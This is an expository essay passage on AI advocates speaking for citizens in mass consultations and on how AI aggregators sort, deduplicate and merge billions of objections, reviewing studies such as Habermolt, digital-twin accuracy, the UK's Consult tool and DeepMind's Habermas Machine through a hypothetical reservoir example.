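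The models' task was also easier than an advocate's. Every participant had already written an opinion on the question under discussion, so the models only had to apply a known opinion to a new draft. A second model estimated the payoffs, and no participant judged whether the new statements were as good. The training rewarded statements for being likely, not for being true. Jarrett and colleagues want simulated participants so that designers can try out a procedure cheaply before real people use it, not to replace people in real decisions.

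### Habermolt

On Habermolt, a public website, the agents do speak for people who are absent. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe how it works:

1. An agent interviews its user and writes what it learns into a memory, a free text that the user can read and edit.
2. At intervals that the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient.
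3. It writes a short opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the consensus statements on offer, and may propose one of its own.
4. The Schulze method, a voting rule, picks a winning statement from all the agents' rankings. The website recalculates the winner whenever an agent or a user changes something.
5. The user can edit or withdraw anything the agent has done, and a weekly email presents one recent action for review.

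Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case the agent first interviews them about that topic. When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the website had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

To test whether opinions reflected the views of absent users, the researchers measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were to each other. Software turned each text into a list of numbers, and the lists were compared by cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745, against 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory opened with the words "Technical safety governance is".

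These figures measure how similar different users' opinions were, not how far each opinion was from its user's view. A group that really agrees should produce similar texts. Also, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 from memory. Low and colleagues argue that differences between the users could not explain such a gap on their own. That seems too confident, since people who sit through an interview about a topic may well have more unusual views on it. The 36 identical openings are better evidence, because it is hard to believe that 36 people would have begun the same way.

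Some users run their agents elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, but those agents' opinions were just as alike (0.747). Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions either, and theirs were, if anything, slightly closer to the rest. So an advocate could have a lot of information about the farmer and still write what it would have written about any farmer. In the Habermolt data, only the interview on the topic seems to make a difference.

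Habermolt's way of combining opinions produces statements that are representative but not very actionable. Low and colleagues compared it with nine other methods on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges to score each winning statement. A statement was representative if, in the judge's view, participants would prefer it to a standard statement that one model had written from all the opinions. Actionability measured how specifically a statement set out who should do what, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Habermolt's method produced the most representative statements, but they scored only 2.2 for actionability with one judge and 1.5 with the other. The most actionable statements, which scored 3.9 and 2.9, came from a single model that had read all the opinions and been told to be specific. A third method, which counted Habermolt's rankings by a different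 rule, came between the two. Each of the other seven methods did worse on both qualities than at least one of these three.

A statement that the ruler must respect local communities would please nearly everyone in the valley, but the ruler could endorse it and still flood the valley. A demand for three years of orchard income for every grower is more useful, but the shopkeepers may not recognise it as theirs. It is unclear how much less representative a specific statement is, because the two judges disagreed and nobody asked the users. For one judge, the specific statements beat the standard one in only 26 per cent of comparisons, while Habermolt's beat it in 62 per cent. For the other, the figures were 87 and 93 per cent, which suggests the ruler could have specific demands with almost no loss of representativeness.

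The last safeguard is that users can correct their agents. Of the 91 people for whom an agent hosted by Habermolt had submitted an opinion, 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but it is at least as likely that most of them never looked, since the service is meant to work without them being there.

The few corrections people made suggest that the agents did not always say what their users would have said. Users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure, and added positions that the agent had left out. One user said of the expert prose, "I don't even know what this is saying." The agents may overstate claims partly because their instructions forbid words like "however" and require a clear claim in the first sentence. The designers wrote these instructions to prevent balanced summaries,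 so relaxing them might make the agents' statements too similar again. The corrections come from 12 exchanges, about half of which followed an email asking users to check the riskiest cases.

When a user corrects an error, the agent's memory and future opinions usually change, but the opinions it has already submitted elsewhere do not. If the farmer finds out in March that her advocate has recorded that she wants to sell, its February objections to the reservoir, the access road and the power line will still contain that mistake. The weekly email might not have warned her, because the language model that chooses which action to show checks the agent's actions against its memory, and the memory is wrong.

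### Knowing one person

Researchers who build digital twins, models that answer new questions as a particular person would, have measured accuracy more directly, by asking the person the same questions. In an early study, J. S. Park and colleagues built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and tested them on a standard US social survey. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives their accuracy as 0.83, or 0.86 when the twins also had survey answers to work from. A score of 1 would mean that a twin matched its person's answers as well as the person did when answering a second time. Models given only demographic facts, such as age and education, scored 0.74, so the interviews added only 0.09. In economic games, where people make choices about money, the twins scored 0.66.

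Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They gave each twin its person's answers to over 500 questions, then compared the twin's answers with the person's in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.833. Across the 19 studies, the twins scored 0.748.

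By comparison, random answers scored 0.629. The same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts. The latter score is statistically indistinguishable from the full twin's. So a model with no information about the farmer would achieve nearly nine tenths of the twin's improvement over random answers.

Average accuracy is a poor guide because most people give fairly ordinary answers to most questions. If 90 per cent of the valley opposes the dam, twins that all oppose it will be right nine times out of ten but wrong about every resident who wants it. Peng and colleagues also checked, for each question, whether people with higher answers had twins with higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relation. Demographic facts alone gave 0.145, so the 500 answers added only a little. *Large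 Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality tests. Many of the models in that study had low errors because they stayed close to the average person. GPT-4, now an old model, was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

Jarrett and colleagues found the opposite about demographics. Their models predicted critiques much better from a participant's past opinions and critiques than from a demographic profile, and adding the profile to the past texts hardly helped. Differences between the two studies may explain the conflicting results. Jarrett's models all had the participant's opinion on the question at hand, and they were scored on predicting how the participant writes as well as what he or she thinks. Peng's twins had to guess opinions on subjects nobody had raised with their people before. An advocate that knows the farmer's taste in music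 and her views on taxes faces the same task as Peng's twins when the ruler announces a reservoir.

The Brazilian study of augmented democracy by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo suggests that AI advocates would represent some groups less accurately than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports 8,719 choices by 267 volunteers between pairs of policies from a list of 67. The researchers fine-tuned six models on half of the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The best model was right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. If the valley's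 residents are more conservative and less educated than people in the cities, as rural populations often are, their advocates would represent them less accurately, even though they have the most to lose.

The same models were much more useful for describing the group. The choices of a random 5 per cent of the volunteers accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in how often the full group picked each policy. When the researchers added predictions for another fifth of the volunteers, this rose to about 75 per cent. Errors about individuals can partly cancel out in a total. This helps a ruler that wants an opinion poll, but not the farmer, because an error in somebody else's favour doesn't correct the error about her. In some tests, the models gave consistent answers less than 70 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies. Gudiño-Rosero concludes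 that language models are not ready for a full system of augmented democracy.

Newer models may do better than those in these studies, several of which are years old. But more capable models still can't recover what a person never told them, and even direct questions leave some errors. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had an AI interviewer talk to 90 people about the minimum wage and preferring domestic applicants in hiring. A model then read the transcripts and estimated each person's position on a policy in each area. Its average accuracy was 82 per cent, even though the interviewer had asked about both topics. Some of the misses may have occurred because people changed their minds during the interview, since they had given their positions beforehand.

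### Asking the person first

An advocate could reduce its errors by staying silent when it is unsure. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested a twin that answered survey questions for its person only if the model gave its answer a probability above 75 per cent. It answered 51 per cent of the questions and passed the rest on. Its answers were off by an average of about one point on a seven-point scale. Halving the work would help, but a citizen who faced 80 bills a week would still have to deal with about 40. It is also unclear whether the threshold catches the cases the model would get wrong. A model may be very confident because it knows what the typical farmer thinks, and still be wrong about an untypical one.

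Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways. They joined a discussion themselves, let an agent interview them and speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI model that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, even though everyone else in the discussion was an AI agent, but they preferred the agents to the single model. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part in person, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

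An earlier stage of the same project is more troubling for advocates whose only job is to object. In 1,000 deliberations, agents for simulated people drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. They agreed at the earliest possible point every time, and the simulated people were readily satisfied. The small model that praised the wealth tax draft showed the same fault on a smaller scale. The researchers saw persistent disagreement only after they switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. If 8 billion advocates approved the reservoir plan this readily, the ruler would learn nothing from their approval.

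In almost 6,000 budget deliberations with simulated people, the outcome also depended on things unrelated to anyone's opinions. Agents had more influence if they were told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative, and if they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 pulled the final budget closer to their person's wishes than agents on any of the four other models, and those on Mistral Large had the least influence. Two neighbours in the valley whose advocates understand them equally well could therefore get different results because one advocate runs on a better model.

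*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) would avoid these problems by having AI help citizens express their views and understand each other's, without speaking on their behalf. The evidence on twins supports this approach, but it would take up the time that people wanted advocates to save. A compromise may be possible for the reservoir. The 40,000 people who would lose their homes have good reason to spend an hour with their advocates and approve the text before it goes out. The billions who live far away could let their advocates report without review, but only facts that somebody can check.

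A citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of citizens studies an issue and recommends a policy, would be a good place to find out how much of what people would say is lost when digital representatives speak for them. The organisers could let the members deliberate as usual while their representatives deliberated separately, then ask the members which recommendations they endorse. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. Anthis and colleagues mention citizens' assemblies only as a possible use of their agents. Ravi and colleagues cite McKinney's list of eleven ways to use AI in assemblies, from setting the agenda to writing consensus statements, but these too are only possible uses. The evidence for advocates in real decisions therefore comes from one small website and from low-stakes experiments.

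### Eight billion reports from a few models

Even advocates that serve their own people well may make the same mistakes as one another, because most of them would probably run on a few companies' models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds in changing pairs. Before any of them had interacted, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than the people's. The researchers attribute this to the agents' shared training. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so the study can't show how much more varied their descriptions would have been with a mixture of models.

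Suppose the ruler asks every advocate to read the geological survey and estimate how likely the hillside is to slide into the lake. Each estimate's error is partly specific to that advocate and partly shared by all of them, perhaps because their models learned from the same outdated textbook. Averaging the estimates removes the individual errors but leaves the shared one.

Statisticians describe the overlap by the correlation r between the errors of any two reports. If each error has variance v (the average of its square, when errors average out to zero), the average of n reports has an error variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent reports has an error variance of v / m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent reports the n correlated ones are worth:

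m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r is 0.01, which few people would notice, 1,000 reports are worth 91 independent ones and 8 billion are worth 100. The total can't exceed 1/r however many advocates report, so at r = 0.1 the limit is ten.

No study seems to have measured r for advocates, and 0.01 is only an illustration. The similarity of 0.745 on Habermolt doesn't estimate r, because two opinions can be alike and both be right. The closest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, whose studies averaged about 700 participants each. They calculate that the twins' average answer to a question estimated the human average about as accurately as the answers of ten real people would have.

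The formula assumes that all the reports estimate the same quantity, that they are equally reliable, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the ruler takes a simple average. Real advocates would fall into groups. If five unrelated models each ran a fifth of them, with a correlation of 0.01 within each group and none between groups, the 8 billion reports would be worth 500 independent ones. That is better, but still a tiny fraction of 8 billion. The formula can also overstate the reports' worth. If every model is biased towards trusting official surveys, this constant bias doesn't appear in r, and adding reports won't reduce it.

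Besides accurate averages, the ruler wants someone to spot what everybody else has missed. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of overlooking a certain flaw in the dam. The chance that a hundred independent reviewers all overlook it is about 1 in 38,000, but for 8 billion advocates who reason identically from the same documents, it is still 90%.

This gives the ruler a reason to ask advocates what their people have seen, and to put less weight on what the advocates themselves think of the plan. An advocate can pass on the engineer's memory of cracked rock even if its own judgement of the hillside is the same as every other advocate's. Her memory could be wrong, but not because of a textbook error that all the models share.

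None of this reduces anybody's claim. If one model writes the objections of all 40,000 valley residents in nearly the same words, 40,000 people are still about to lose their homes, and counting them as a hundred would be a serious mistake. The formula applies only to the evidence about those claims, such as the advocates' estimates of how much their people would mind leaving. The ruler could learn more about that by sending someone to ask a hundred residents in person.

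## Sorting billions of objections

Even if every advocate is faithful, the ruler still has 8 billion texts. A cheap model can read them all for about $160,000, but the ruler also needs to know which ones to answer, which to investigate, and which should stop the dam. Triage means sorting objections by what they need. An aggregator could do it in five steps:

1. Split each submission into separate objections.
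2. Merge objections that make the same point, keeping a count of the people who made it and a link to every original.
3. Group the merged objections by theme, such as compensation, safety or fish.
4. Check the facts that they rely on.
5. Route each one to a standard answer, to closer study, or to someone who can halt the decision.

### Splitting and merging

The farmer's submission contains at least three objections, about the cost model, the compensation and having to leave. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) separated objections like these on a large scale. They collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules and used a language model to split the readable ones into 13.6 million claims. One comment, from the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed exempting a government database from parts of a privacy law. The model split that comment into five claims, each of which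 makes sense on its own.

Splitting an objection into parts can lose its conditions. For example, a resident might accept the reservoir provided that her whole village moves together, but the aggregator may record that she accepts the reservoir and, separately, that she has a view about moving villages.

Some submissions drop out before they can be split. On Regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments, the researchers could use only about 71 per cent of the comments, mostly because the rest had no readable text outside their attachments. This is worrying because an engineer's map of a fault is more likely to arrive as an attachment than a general complaint about dams is.

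To merge duplicates, Spangher and colleagues used MinHash, a method that breaks each text into short overlapping fragments and checks with little computation whether two texts share most of them. It reduced 10.79 million comments to 7.94 million groups. The largest group contained 98,422 nearly identical comments on a review of national monuments. But 98.7 per cent of the groups contained a single comment, and some of these were probably paraphrases of other comments, which MinHash can't detect. Eight billion advocates would each describe the same problem in different words, so MinHash would merge very few of their objections.

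The aggregator therefore has to compare meanings, but there are far too many possible pairs (3.2 × 10¹⁹) to check each one. The usual shortcut is to turn each objection into a text embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates on a map with hundreds of dimensions, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Habermolt used embeddings to measure how similar opinions were. An index divides the map into regions, so a search for an objection's neighbours only has to look in nearby regions. A clustering program can then group objections that lie close together.

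If a language model compared each objection with only its 20 nearest neighbours, it would make 160 billion comparisons. These would cost about $6.5 million, whereas comparing every pair at the same price per comparison would cost $1.3 quadrillion.

Texts that lie close together don't always make the same point. "The hillside will slide" and "the hillside will not slide" are about the same thing and may be near neighbours. Spangher and colleagues ran into this kind of difficulty when they matched agencies' published responses to the comments they addressed. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed matches that are correct with the share of correct matches that are found, and is 1 at best. Embeddings alone scored 0.49, and adding a model that processes both texts together raised this to 0.69. At six agencies the score was below 0.1, though each had at most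 25 true matches to test on.

They also tested the full process, with a larger model as the final judge, on a proceeding about internet regulation in which the agency had cited individual comments. The process recovered 88 per cent of about 1,200 known links. That is good for a survey of public comments, but it missed about one in eight links to comments that the agency had thought worth citing.

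The aggregator should merge objections only when it is confident that they are the same, even if this leaves it with many more groups. If it fails to merge two versions of the same objection, somebody does some work twice. Merging different objections is worse, because a fault may go unnoticed if the report of it is grouped with a million complaints that dams are unsafe in earthquakes.

### Consult and the missing themes

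The best public evidence on grouping by theme comes from Consult, a tool built by the Incubator for AI, a team in the UK government. Its open-source software, ThemeFinder, generates a list of themes from the responses to a consultation question. Officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes. The government's page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts current spending on such analysis at about £20 million a year and reports that Consult looked 400 times cheaper in initial testing.

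*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes Consult's first live test, on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers checked the themes Consult had given each response and corrected them where necessary. They left the themes unchanged for 60 per cent of the responses, and the average F1 score was 0.76. (If Consult chose themes A and B and the reviewer wanted A, B and C, that response scored 0.8.) The corrections hardly changed the order of the themes by frequency.

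Consult was bad at noticing missing themes. Both it and the reviewers could label a response "Other" if its reason wasn't on the list. Consult did this 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given", which Consult had applied.

Some of the 793 labels were reviewers' mistakes, and the reviewers later concluded that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced at the start. Many were therefore lost when Consult and the officials shortened that list. This suggests that an aggregator should keep the long list, because the model that sorts the objections can work with ten thousand themes even though the ruler may want to see only ten.

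Later scores were higher. On a call for views by the Independent Water Commission, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers, according to the government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports the largest test, done for the Department for Work and Pensions, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses about reforms to disability benefits. Consult scored 0.816 when compared with a reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 when compared with each other. It performed about the same for disabled and non-disabled respondents.

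The design of the test favoured Consult, so the results don't show that it sorts better than people do. The reviewers started from Consult's labels, so a reviewer who pressed "save" without reading would have given it a perfect score. It was harder for reviewers to agree with each other. If two people each correct a different 10 per cent of Consult's labels, each still agrees with Consult on 90 per cent, but they agree with each other on only 80 per cent. Experts also gave feedback on the list of themes between the phase that compared reviewers with each other and the later phase that scored Consult. A fairer test would have people label some responses without seeing Consult's labels.

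The other problem matters more for the reservoir. When the Incubator for AI checked whether Consult ranked the themes correctly, it left out any theme with fewer than 5 per cent of the responses to a question. Among 8 billion objections, a theme would need 400 million supporters to be included, and the objection about the fault line has three. Reviewers also found that 4.5 per cent of responses gave a reason that wasn't on the list. The Incubator reasonably took this as reassurance that no common theme was missing, but the same share of 8 billion objections is 360 million.

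### Four models, four sets of themes

Consult's evaluations compare one system with its reviewers. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models would sort the same comments the same way. They gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models were 93 to 96 per cent accurate at identifying whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, measured on 150 comments the researchers had labelled.

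The models agreed far less about each comment's main argument. When they could name it freely, all four chose the same theme for only 1.4 per cent of the comments, even after software merged labels with similar meanings. A convenience store worker wrote that customers also want hot food, and that having to display a fixed number of fresh items would make food spoil. One model filed this under the burden on small shops and another under wasted stock. Both descriptions are reasonable, but an official who reads only the themes would learn of a different problem from each.

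The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 categories written by nutrition experts. Agreement among all four models rose to 29.9 per cent, but they matched the researchers' choice of category only 41 to 70 per cent of the time. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hides disagreement about what a comment means but doesn't resolve it. They propose using disagreement between models to decide which comments a person should read.

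This is a sensible idea for a thousand comments, but on these figures it would send about 70 per cent of the objections to people even with a fixed list, or 5.6 billion for the reservoir. It might work better with a narrower question, such as whether an objection reports a physical danger, because the models would probably agree more often. The study covers one fairly technical rule, and some of the disagreement comes from forcing each comment under a single theme. An aggregator that split comments first and allowed several themes for each would avoid some of that disagreement.

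Even accurate information about who supports or opposes the reservoir is of little use to the ruler, because the farmer, the engineer and the people who dislike all dams all oppose it but need different responses.

### What a model expects people to say

A ruler could try to save time by asking a model in advance what people will object to, and using the answer as its list of themes. To test how well models can anticipate objections, Spangher and colleagues had them write comments on 558 sets of proposed rules, then compared these with the comments people had sent. Without extra help, the five models' claims matched a real one only 18 to 30 per cent of the time.

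The models also argued differently from people. Procedure was the subject of 60 per cent of GPT-5-mini's claims, compared with 16 per cent of human ones. Arguments from personal experience made up 0.8 per cent of its claims, compared with 5.8 per cent of human ones, and outright opposition made up 5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent. Asking a model to write as a labour union or a member of the public hardly changed which real arguments it found. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from comments on other rules helped more, raising its matches from 18.1 to 24.7 per cent. These figures don't measure the quality of the models' criticism, because an unmatched claim may still be a good one that nobody made.

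The results don't measure sorting either, since the models wrote these comments rather than classifying them. Spangher and colleagues suspect that a model summarising a hundred thousand comments would lean towards procedure in the same way, but they didn't test this. The results are more directly a warning about advocates. An advocate that knows little about the farmer may object to the length of the consultation period and never mention her orchard, and even careful sorting can't recover what her comment leaves out.

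### What a random sample misses

Sorting all 8 billion objections is wasteful for measuring common views, since pollsters can learn what a country thinks from a few thousand people. A random sample of one million would show what share of people object to large dams in general to within about 0.1 percentage points.

Now suppose that only 1,000 of the 8 billion people hold a certain objection. The chance that one randomly chosen person is not among them is 1 − 1,000/8,000,000,000. The chance that a million randomly chosen people all aren't is

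(1 − 1,000/8,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.88

So the sample will probably not include the objection. To have a 95 per cent chance of including it, the ruler would need to sample about 24 million people. A sample of a million would include one of the three engineers who know about the fault only about once in 2,700 attempts. For a 95 per cent chance of including one, the ruler would need to sample 5 billion people, which is so many that the ruler might as well read every objection.

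The ruler can do better by sampling some groups more heavily than others. A million random draws would include about five of the valley's 40,000 residents, so the ruler could treat the valley as a separate group and include everyone in it. This works for the valley because the ruler knows where it is, but the ruler doesn't know where the engineers live or that it should look for them.

Grouping people by what they say does not solve this. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) chose small samples of product reviews, hotel reviews and political posts for a model to summarise. They first classified every text by sentiment, topic and emotion, then picked a sample with roughly the same mix as the whole. Their samples of 20 opinions scored between 0.65 and 0.68 (F1) for covering the topics in the full set, against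 0.57 for random samples. The summarising model read about 97.5 per cent less text.

This is a good way to summarise what most hotel guests think, but it works against the engineers. In the simplest version, each topic gets places in proportion to its share of the opinions, rounded to a whole number. With 20 places, a topic with less than 2.5 per cent of the opinions gets none. The method also favours texts that use many words from the main topics. The score could easily fail to reflect the loss, because language models also drew up the list of topics for the full set, and omitting a fact missing from that list could not lower the score.

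### Searching for novelty

To find a rare fact, the aggregator should read every objection and look for new information. One way is to measure how far each objection's embedding lies from the nearest large group and pick out those that are far away. This would find the objection from the only person to report a protected bat in a cave, but it would also pick out a lot of nonsense, because nonsense is unlike the other objections too.

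It could miss the objection "A fault runs under the dam site" because it closely resembles millions of general remarks that dams can collapse in earthquakes. A second test should therefore check whether each objection contains a place, an observation or a record that the ruler's own documents lack. The objection from the engineer who saw cracked rock in a tunnel thirty years ago passes this test, no matter how many other people have worried about earthquakes.

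The aggregator should then assess how the plan would change if the objection were true. A correction to the date of the valley's oldest bridge may be new and accurate without affecting the plan, whereas a geological fault under the dam would change it whatever else people had said. A model can assess this before anyone knows whether the fault exists, so experts have fewer claims to check.

None of the evaluations of Consult measured whether it could find a single decisive fact, and its record with "Other" suggests that a model given a list of themes may miss what isn't on the list unless it is prompted to look. Newer models may well be better at this. Someone outside the team could easily test it by hiding a few hundred true but obscure objections among the real ones and counting how many reach an expert. That count would be the most useful number for deciding how far to trust the sorting.

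### Checking facts without circularity

Many objections rest on claims that a model can check against documents, such as how much the compensation offer covers or how much water the city's mains lose. If the documents confirm that the cost model values young orchards at zero, the ruler can correct the error and answer all the farmers together.

But a check against the ruler's documents can't show that the documents are wrong. If the official survey found no fault, an automatic checker will mark the engineers' report as contradicted by the evidence, and the report will look least credible when it matters most. The aggregator should separate objections that misread the survey, which can get a standard answer, from those that report observations missing from it, which someone has to investigate.

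How closely to look depends on the stakes. Suppose that drilling boreholes costs $1 million and would reveal the fault if there is one, and that a dam built on it would cause $10 billion of damage. Drilling is worthwhile if

p × $10 billion > $1 million

where p is the probability that the engineers are right. The ruler should drill if p is above 1 in 10,000. It can think the engineers almost certainly mistaken and still have good reason to send a drilling team.

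### Setting the thresholds

Such low thresholds cause trouble when there are 8 billion objections. Suppose 8,000 of them deserve a week of an expert's time, and a model flags 99 per cent of those but also one in every thousand of the rest. It will flag about 8 million objections, of which only about one in a thousand deserves that week. Reviewing them all would take about 160,000 years of expert time.

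The remedy is to use several filters, each more careful and more expensive than the last. GPT-6 Astra could read each of the 8 million flagged objections with a few pages of the survey, at 10,000 tokens per objection, for about $800,000 at its list price. Merging objections first would reduce the number further. But each filter can throw out the objection about the fault line, and if five successive filters each let through 95 per cent of the important objections, they may lose almost a quarter of them.

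A halt needs a higher threshold than a study because a halt can itself do harm. If the cities have no safe water and the reservoir would prevent 15,000 deaths a year, a month's delay would lead to about 1,250 deaths. If a collapse would kill 50,000 people, a month's halt to check the fault is justified in that case only if the chance of a collapse is above 2.5 per cent. If the cities only want cheaper water, and a month's delay would cost their inhabitants $25 million, a much smaller chance of a collapse would justify the halt.

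The ruler can often avoid this choice by halting only what it can't undo. Engineers can drill boreholes while others plan the pipes, and the ruler loses no time unless the results arrive after the dam is ready to build. Clearing the valley or filling the lake should wait for the results.

Some objections should get closer study however a model judges their text. The ruler knows whose homes and graves the plan would flood, so it can send everything from those people to closer study, even if their advocates express it clumsily. An hour for each of the valley's 40,000 residents comes to about 20 years of work for one person, which is feasible for a project of this size. A refusal over the burial ground should go straight to whoever can halt the flooding, because checking facts won't settle it.

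People who set the thresholds will tend to notice only false positives, because each one takes up an expert's week and the expert complains. A false negative is a sound objection that got a standard answer, and nobody hears about it until the hillside slides. A ruler that wants its reservoir also has a reason to raise the threshold, since every objection sent for study may delay the plan.

Officials who know the policy can help. In the Scottish consultation, they split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics into one theme for each, so that the analysis would include what they needed for the decision. But the same power would let the reservoir's ruler merge "fault under the dam" into "general safety concerns". Someone independent of the ruler should therefore set the thresholds, preferably before any objections arrive, and the ruler should publish them.

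Human review of every decision is not a realistic safeguard. DSIT, the UK's technology department, promised in 2025 that officials would always review Consult's themes and how it sorts responses into them. Reviewers in the benefits consultation took a median of 19 seconds per response. At that speed, reviewing 8 billion responses would take 21,000 years of work. People can instead check a sample of the routine decisions, where common errors will show up.

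Advocates could help correct the rare errors. If the aggregator tells each advocate where it has put an objection, the engineer's advocate can see that her report of cracked rock has ended up among complaints about large dams, and ask for it to be moved. An advocate would have time to check this, unlike most citizens. But advocates might also contest every decision they dislike, so the aggregator would have to require them to name the fact it had missed.

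## Combining objections into one statement with an AI mediator

Sorting leaves the aggregator with groups of related objections. Thousands of people in the valley may have objected to the compensation, some because it ignores lost harvests and others because it ignores shops or would scatter a village across three towns. The ruler can't negotiate with each of them separately, so it needs a short statement that they would accept as their own.

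An AI mediator can draft a single statement from many people's objections. The best-studied mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people can reach agreement by giving each other reasons. Jarrett and colleagues tested digital representatives on discussions from the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

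### How the machine writes a statement

The machine consists of two language models and a voting rule. Both models are fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, an early DeepMind model. A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A generative model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements, for example 32.
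3. A reward model reads one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how much that person would agree with it. Repeating this for every person and every candidate gives each person a predicted ranking.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings, and the candidates that do best go to the group.
5. The members rank these candidates themselves, and the same method picks a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
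7. The generative model drafts new candidates from the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round of critiques.

The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings to predict which of two statements a person with a given opinion would prefer. In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues recount that when researchers tested the machine with parts removed, the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 mattered most for how strongly people endorsed the statements. Drafting many versions and choosing the best also did well in DeliberationBench, a 2025 test of language models that deliberate with each other. Zaghouani (2026) reports in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* that this method beat the best deliberation procedure there by a factor of six, and takes the result as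 a warning against needless complexity. An aggregator might therefore do better to draft and choose than to let thousands of advocates argue.

### A vote among seven neighbours

The Schulze method compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose seven people in the valley want to agree on a demand, and the machine offers them three:

- A: Pay every grower for three years of lost harvests.
- B: Move each village together to one new site.
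- C: Don't build until the cities have repaired their leaking mains.

Three young growers rank the options A, B, C. Two shopkeepers, who will lose their customers if the village scatters, rank them B, C, A. Two old growers most want to stay and would otherwise take the money and go their own way, so they rank them C, A, B.

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 5 to 2 |
| B against C | B wins 5 to 2 |
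| C against A | C wins 4 to 3 |

Every demand loses to one of the others, so whichever is chosen, a majority would prefer something else. The Schulze method resolves this cycle by comparing chains of victories, each of which is only as strong as its narrowest victory. A beats B and B beats C with five votes each, so the chain from A to C has strength 5. C beats A with only four votes, so A ranks above C. The only chain from B to A runs through C and has strength 4, while A beats B with five votes, so A also ranks above B and wins.

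The Schulze method suits an AI mediator that drafts dozens of statements, because many will be near-copies. Suppose the mediator had drafted demand A in two wordings, and two of the three young growers preferred one wording while the third preferred the other. If people voted only for their favourite, the growers' votes would split, and the more popular wording would tie with B and C instead of winning. Under the Schulze method, one of the two wordings still wins as long as everyone ranks them next to each other, because each does as well against B and C as A did.

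Demand A wins even though four of the seven prefer C and the shopkeepers like A least. The critiques are a chance to fix this. A shopkeeper can point out that A pays her nothing, and the machine might then propose compensating everyone who earns a living in the valley for three years of lost income, with a new site for any village that wants to stay together. All seven might rank that first, but the text no longer includes the old growers' objection to building the dam at all.

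### The experiments

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

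The machine beat amateurs by a modest margin, and neither side could revise its statement in response to critiques. A panel of 155 people who had not taken part rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Some of the machine's advantage may therefore come from good writing.

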